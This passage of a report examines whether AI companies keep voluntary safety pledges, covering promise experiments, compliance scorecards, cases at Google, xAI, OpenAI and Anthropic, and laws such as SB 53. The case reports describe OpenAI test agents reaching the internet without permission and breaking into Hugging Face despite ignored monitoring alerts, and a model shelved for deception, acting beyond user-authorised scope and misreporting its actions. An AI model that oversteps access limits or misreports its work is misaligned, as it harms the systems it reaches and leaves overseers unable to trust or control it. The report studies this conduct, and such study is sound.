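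All the advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder rather than of the oath itself. With about 67 advisers in each group, the difference is also close to the smallest the study could distinguish from chance. Still, it suggests that a broad promise made long ago can affect a decision if people are reminded of it at the right moment. The timing of the reminder may matter more than the precise wording of the promise. A company could use both by asking the executive who approves a release to sign a statement, just beforehand, that the model has passed the specific tests the company's policy requires.

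### From one person to a board

Company boards decide as groups, and groups may treat promises differently from individuals. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the die game with individuals and with teams of two who discussed their choices in an online chat. Teams were about as likely as individuals to make a clear promise to roll (56% and 57%), but they kept only 27% of those promises, compared with 60% for individuals. Teams that could not send messages rolled 21% of the time, so promising made little difference to what teams did.

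Nielsen and colleagues think team members cheated because discussion helped them justify acting in their own interest. The researchers also tested whether members cheated out of loyalty to each other, since both received the same payment. They gave some players a silent partner who shared the payment but had no say. These players cooperated more than individuals did, so loyalty is not the explanation.

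This is the closest of these experiments to a board's situation, but it still differs greatly. The teams were pairs of anonymous students with a few dollars at stake. Directors know each other, keep minutes and take legal advice, and may have to explain their decision to shareholders, employees or a court. Some of this could make them more careful about a public promise, but their duties to the company could also give them a respectable reason to break one.

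None of the experiments can show whether a board would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to keep a safety pledge. A person who gives up $4 to keep a promise might not give up $4,000. The subjects also decided whether to keep promises they had made themselves, whereas at a company one chief executive may sign a pledge and a successor may have to decide whether to keep it. And the subjects couldn't rewrite their promises first, as a company can with its safety framework.

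## Scorecards of AI companies against their pledges

Enough time has passed since the AI pledges for researchers to check what signatories did. Several groups have published scorecards, which turn a pledge or policy into a list of questions and mark each company against them. Scorecards measure compliance, or at least the part that companies have made public.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the official text. For evidence, they used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not press reports, leaks or outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed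 that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 52%, probably because of a correction to Palantir's scores. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 23% in some of the paper's figures because of the same correction. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment.

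| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Example of what earned a point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | Not making audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Publishing a model's benchmark results |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Working with a child-protection charity |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Belonging to a government-run consortium |
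| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Describing tests by the company's own staff |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Offering free courses on AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% | Extending an existing reward scheme to AI systems |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Mentioning a programme against insider threats |

The 92% is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models, so the promise did not apply to them, but Wang and colleagues still gave them full marks. Leaving out those marks would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

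The scoring was also generous where the wording was vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Transformer's 2024 review *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had found a similar problem with schemes that reward people for reporting weaknesses. Those run by Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as ways to make a model help with misuse. All three companies earned a point for including AI systems in their schemes.

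### From a promise to a score

In the commitment on model weights, the companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. The programme was to match the protection that the companies give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues made this promise one of their 30 indicators.

Anthropic earned the point because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme as part of a security standard. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence of a programme covering Nova, its main model at the time. OpenAI also scored zero. Outsiders could not tell from the framework whether Anthropic's programme was robust, and Amazon may have had an excellent one that it never described.

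The researchers combined this with two other indicators. Anthropic earned a second point for describing how it secures its model weights. It missed the third, for giving access only to staff who need it, because it described access-control tools in its policy but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Two points out of three gave it 67% on the commitment, and each point added 3.3 percentage points to its overall score.

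A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that too much openness about security could weaken it. But they argue that companies should give public evidence for such prominent public promises, and that companies control their own scores by choosing what to release. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. These are good reasons for more disclosure, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

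Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. About half the scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion, and Wang and colleagues attribute them mainly to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. If trained readers with the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the scores, customers and investors will often be unable to recognise a breach.

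### Early signatories and the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the Forum's six members at the time were the July signatories other than Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company is not enough for a firm conclusion, but signing early did not guarantee a high score.

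According to the Frontier Model Forum's timeline, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the launch. Membership may have improved companies' conduct, since the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help them comply with voluntary commitments. The four founders scored between 73% and 83%, and the two later members scored 67% each, but we would also expect this gap if the companies most committed to safety practices had founded the Forum.

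Membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues treated it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that circulates information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members falls from 34 to about 31 points. The Forum announced what it called a "first-of-its-kind" information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the scoring period had ended. Members may have shared information informally before then, but Wang and colleagues awarded the points for membership rather than for any known exchange.

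Selection could explain most of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better than those of later signatories. Several of the September signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products for businesses and governments, and the researchers considered some commitments a poor fit for companies that develop few models of their own. The early joiners of the electricity industry's Climate Challenge had a similar advantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that the early AI signatories scored higher because they had more time, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

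The scorecard also counts things that companies did before they signed, so a company could score well without changing its behaviour. The automated search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which includes the six months before the first signing. Adobe earned a point for founding an industry group on labelling digital content, which it did in 2019, nearly four years before it made the commitments.

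### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit that began on 10 February 2025 (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more companies later joined the original 16. The table sorts all 20 using the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

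| Published by December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document | IBM (summary of existing practices), Samsung (framework for AI on devices) | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

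Three of the original 16 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published frameworks before they signed. Seven of the other 13 later published one. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft at about the same time but did not finish it until August. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged soon after the deadline that most of the 16 had failed to meet every component of the promise. It gave Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft.

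The rush before the deadline is some of the best evidence that an AI pledge changed what companies did. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen the same ten days by chance. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two prominent Chinese developers that did not sign, still had no framework in mid-2026. But some of the signatories might have published a framework later anyway, and writing a document is much easier than holding back a model. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, a forum post by the creator of one tracker of the Seoul commitments, complained that policies published that week let companies abandon their promises if competitors were doing worse.

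The remaining companies do not seem to have caught up after missing the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months later.

### What the frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks which of nine elements each of the 12 published frameworks contains. All 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine describe conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. Without that, a model could pass a test because the testers did not try hard enough.

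These counts record whether an element is present, not how strong it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. It uses 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

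The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the other seven ranged from 18% down to 8% for Cohere. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

The results look very different from METR's. All 12 frameworks contain something on accountability, but seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a role similar to an executive in charge of risk. Almost none described a process for finding kinds of danger the company had not already listed.

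Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. To see what is already feasible, they combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. The result was 51%, nearly three times the median. A typical company could therefore greatly improve its written framework by copying its competitors, though its practice might not change.

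A company may also take more precautions than its framework describes, or ignore the ones it promised. The researchers reply that a framework should contain the practices they looked for, so a low score probably means the company has described inadequate risk management. They also admit that their method can't detect when a threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model or when an auditor has too little expertise.

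They found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach but promise to explain why publicly. A company that weakens its framework without giving reasons seems to break that part of the promise, even if it follows the new version perfectly.

### Grades from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct than the other scorecards. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.

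The table compares the overall grades with those of earlier editions. The first column comes from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and the second from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Numerical scores, where available, are out of 4.3.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
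| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
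| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The average score of the seven companies graded in both summers changed little, from 1.40 in 2025 to 1.47 in 2026. The comparison is rough because the indicators and the panel changed slightly. The newest edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades.

Although the averages have held steady, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR had counted all four among the eight companies that described conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

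Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B− between the two summers, even though the company had revised its pause commitment in February 2026. The reviewers criticised the revision but gave Anthropic credit for detailed thresholds and outside reviews. A company can earn a better grade with a longer, more detailed framework even if that framework constrains it less.

The index also can't be used to judge whether signing pledges improves conduct, because it counts signing as part of good conduct. Its indicators include taking part in the Seoul commitments and endorsing a statement the Institute organised in 2025 against developing superintelligence. Another is answering the Institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. If signatories score higher than non-signatories, part of the difference comes from the credit they get for signing.

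The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing companies' openness than for comparing their hidden precautions, such as how well they protect model weights.

### No measurement from before the pledges

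None of these scorecards measured the companies before they signed. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 White House indicators at the end of 2024, which would be a small improvement if it had already met 22 in June 2023 and a large one if it had met five. Competition, new laws or pressure from customers could have caused even a large improvement.

The closest thing to an earlier rating is a 2023 assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored companies' policies against recommendations from the British government. Google DeepMind received 75%, losing points mainly because it had not yet published a policy on managing risk as its models became more capable. This score can't serve as a baseline for the later ratings because the criteria were different. The assessment also came after the White House commitments, so it can't show what companies were like before their first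 pledge.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. Such reports would help outsiders check compliance, but companies have an incentive to credit their pledges with work they had already planned.

Researchers could instead reconstruct a baseline for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues have released their search scripts and sources, so others could apply the same 30 indicators to documents published before July 2023. They could also score developers that never signed, at both dates, to see how much companies improved without the pledge. The main difficulty would be missing documents, since companies often remove old pages from their websites. A missing page could turn a 1 into a 0 in the earlier scores and make the pledge look more effective than it was, unless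 researchers could recover the page from a web archive.

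## Case reports: what AI companies did when a pledge became costly

Many of the actions the scorecards measure, such as publishing a document or joining an industry body, take an AI company little effort. A pledge is harder to keep when doing so would delay a product or stop a training run. The best-documented cases come from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. In some of them, we can weigh the pledge's influence against other possible reasons for the decision, such as fear of a lawsuit, government pressure or a model's poor performance.

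### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about its safety testing. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every significant new model. In Seoul it had also promised "public transparency" about its testing, and to disclose "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, quoted that wording in an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind.

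Journalists noticed the gap within days. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) because it considered the release "experimental". The following week, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had violated both pledges. Google published a model card some weeks after the release, but an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune (2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome".

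In August a group of UK lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul promise. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google also said it had given the institute the model only after release.

Google's defence has some basis in the wording. Neither pledge set a deadline for the report, and the Seoul text called for outside testing only "as appropriate". However, neither pledge made an exception for experimental releases, and the public could use the model whatever Google called it. To keep the promise, Google would have had to release the model a few weeks later or finish the card a few weeks sooner. Either would have been a minor change compared with stopping a training run, but Google still put the release first, and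 the only visible consequence was criticism.

xAI's Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a date, the French summit of February 2025. The draft that xAI published in time covered only future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that the company had missed this second date too. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July and finished the framework in August, six months after the summit. It does not seem to have explained the delay in public. A framework costs little more than staff time, so expense is a poor explanation for missing the date. More likely, xAI expected to lose little by being late, and the mild reaction suggests it was right.

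### Clauses about rivals and disputed wording

A company can also write exceptions into a promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

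There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous capability once a competitor has released it to the public. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the competitor's system is dangerous enough to count. The clause is also a weak deterrent, since a careless AI company would lose little if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards too. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could free all of them from their promises.

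In February 2026 OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what another part of the framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had thereby broken a California law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

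OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the same document in which it announced that the model had passed. OpenAI may have read its own policy correctly, but a company that interprets its own promises can nearly always find a reading under which it complied. Following the Midas Project's reading would have required OpenAI to build the extra safeguards or release the model later.

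### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the promise to pause as covering both development and deployment.

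Anthropic kept the promise when it first had to apply stricter safeguards. In May 2025 it introduced level 3 protections for some models, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these protections, and that it did so "at reasonable costs". This is a self-assessment, but a plausible one, because Anthropic had described the safeguards in detail before it needed them.

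The promise to pause did not last until a test. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without it, and gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.
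- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Together these reasons imply that the old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that would have hurt the company, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers during a long pause. Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

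Anthropic was more direct about its competitors in other statements. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. This is a serious argument if the company that pauses is more careful than the others, but any company can believe this about itself, and outsiders have few ways to check.

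Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. Every three to six months, the company will publish a report on the risks from its models, with outside review in some circumstances. When Anthropic announced the change, none of its models required that review. The new policy gives outsiders more information but no longer commits the company to stop unilaterally. Anthropic had issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 by the end of May, so outsiders also have to keep track of changes to the policy.

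Anthropic changed its policy openly and before the condition for pausing had been met, which Guzman and Meyer would distinguish from ordinary cheating. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. They have a point about the promise's value. A promise to pause is useful mainly because others can rely on it when pausing becomes difficult, and a company that can withdraw it shortly before then has promised little more than to pause if it can do so without much sacrifice.

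The most prominent criticism came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges from the Center's announcement. The Center accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting such AI to investors as an advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included safety researchers, Nobel Prize and Fields Medal winners, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, and a few founders of other AI companies.

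*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" does not fit the February change, which the company announced with a long explanation. The stronger part of the complaint is that Anthropic kept using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff after removing one of the promises behind it.

Investors do not seem to have minded much that Anthropic dropped its promise. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center's own newsletter. The sale might have raised more if Anthropic had kept the promise, but investors might have paid less for a company that could have to stop work. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that a company may gain more than it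 loses by dropping a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's tests and the warnings it missed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to run tests of this kind, and its framework depends on them. So the company was keeping its promise when the harm occurred, but the test was unsafe.

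Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the break-in and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

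Stopping one evaluation in June would have cost very little, so this was probably a failure of judgement rather than a choice of profit over safety. The pledges did not help, because they were promises to test and did not cover what staff should do when a test goes wrong. OpenAI has since adopted a more precise rule. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The experiments on oaths suggest that such a rule should work better than a general promise to be careful, since it specifies one action and applies at the moment of decision.

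Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the break-in appeared to show that OpenAI's models had already reached the "Critical" risk level, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, one level below that. The other, an unreleased research model, did most of the damage. OpenAI makes these ratings itself, so the experts could not trigger the pause.

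### Stricter safeguards for Astra

The following month OpenAI did slow work on a different model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI promises in its framework that such a model will have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent.

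OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models that the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI did not say how much money the delays or the monitoring cost.

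The delay to the product was short. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow within days. As designed, the framework slowed OpenAI down until OpenAI itself judged its safeguards ready.

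The framework's influence is hard to separate from that of the break-in. OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, and the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company later in August. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) also describes a June request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. By August the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" it of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). If OpenAI expected the government to review its next model, it had another good reason to look careful.

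OpenAI required monitoring of training and tests involving tools for all models at least as capable as Sol, including models it had not rated Critical. The break-in alone can explain that rule. But after 7 August, OpenAI added a requirement for Astra alone to monitor every use of the model with tools. This requirement followed directly from the rating, so it is the best evidence in this case that a published threshold changed what the company did. The evidence is still weak, because OpenAI might have watched its strongest model more closely after July even without a framework.

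### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately.

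OpenAI showed real restraint in giving up a planned release because of its own tests, but it is less clear which promise it was keeping. In August the company had named the threshold in its framework that required it to act, but in September Jain referred only to a "bar". The published thresholds concern dangerous capabilities such as hacking, not how honestly a model describes its work, so OpenAI may have applied an internal standard that it had never publicly promised to follow.

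OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an AI system work unsupervised would not want one that misreports what it did, so a safety failure on these tests was also a product defect. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. With those models to sell, OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its product line by shelving the next one.

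The timing suggests legal and political motives too. State attorneys general were already investigating the July break-in, and another incident caused by a model with known problems would have been hard to defend in court. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, where six companies signed the White House accord. Jain's explanation may still be true, but OpenAI had enough other reasons to shelve the model that we can't attribute the decision to a pledge.

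### What the cases share

| Case | Cost of keeping the promise | How the public found out | Other pressures on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's model card | Low: a few weeks' delay | Anyone could see that it was missing | Competition to release the leading model |
| xAI's framework | Low: staff time | A watchdog checked the date | Unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Moderate: more safeguards or a later release | A watchdog compared the release with the framework | Competition |
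| Anthropic's promise to pause | Possibly very high | The company announced the change | Competition; little prospect of regulation |
| Astra's safeguards | Moderate: weeks of delay and extra computing | The company announced them | The break-in; government scrutiny |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Moderate: one release | The press reported it | A flawed product; investigations; a White House meeting |

The difficulty of keeping a promise does not by itself explain whether companies kept it. Google and xAI were late with documents they could easily have produced on time, while OpenAI accepted larger sacrifices in August and September. The companies that showed restraint did so when other pressures also favoured it, and for weeks rather than years. These cases include no example of a pledge restraining a company when its commercial, legal and political interests all favoured going ahead.

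In the disputed cases, the companies also controlled what their promises meant. Google called its release experimental, OpenAI explained what its clause had meant, and Anthropic rewrote its policy. None admitted a breach, which probably limited the damage to their reputations.

### Why publicised cases are a biased sample

We can't infer from six cases at four companies how often AI companies keep promises when doing so is against their interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies face 100 such decisions, keep the promise in 80 and break it in 20. If the public hears about 5% of the kept promises and 25% of the broken ones, it will know of four kept promises and five broken ones, and will conclude that companies break most of their promises. The public can also overestimate how often companies keep promises. If companies keep only 40 of the 100 but announce half of those, while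 outsiders discover a tenth of the 60 breaches, the public will know of 20 kept promises and six broken ones.

Both kinds of bias probably affect the real cases. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a document, so failures to publish are overrepresented. Journalists don't report that a company ran a promised test and found nothing. Companies also like to announce their own restraint, as OpenAI did in August, but they usually don't disclose a decision to ignore an alert.

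The break-in suggests that many incidents are not made public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing only in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. California has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Investigators have examined OpenAI more closely than its competitors, so its long list of known incidents does not show that it is the most careless company. Developers such as Mistral are missing from these cases because they have no safety framework to break, which does not count in their favour.

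Researchers could get a fairer sample by listing every major model that the signatories have released since 2023 and checking whether each company published the promised report by the release date. This would include cases of compliance and failure that drew no attention. It would not work for decisions that leave no public trace, such as whether to stop a test after an alert. Somebody outside the company would need access to its internal records to check those.

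## From AI pledge to deadline, audit and law

An AI company's promise becomes more binding when an outsider can decide what it means and whether the company has kept it. Legislatures have made parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory, courts can sometimes hold a company to its public statements, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. But a pledge can also give governments a reason not to legislate.

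### From the Seoul wording to statutes

Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists promises made by AI developers. Lawmakers in the United States have made one of them, publishing a safety framework, compulsory for the largest developers. They have not done the same for the promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own "intolerable" thresholds.

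The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning. The Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

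In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported enough. The legislators were hardening this voluntary practice into law, as governments did when they wrote Rio principles into treaties.

The law also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The Midas Project could therefore allege in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law, as well as broken a promise, by not following its framework. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the law, and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53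 did not stop Anthropic from removing the promise to pause from that policy two months later.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Hochul dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

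The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds Meta. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is the closest any of these texts comes to the Seoul promise not to deploy. The company still makes that judgement, but the European Commission can demand information and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

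| Subject | Seoul promise | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
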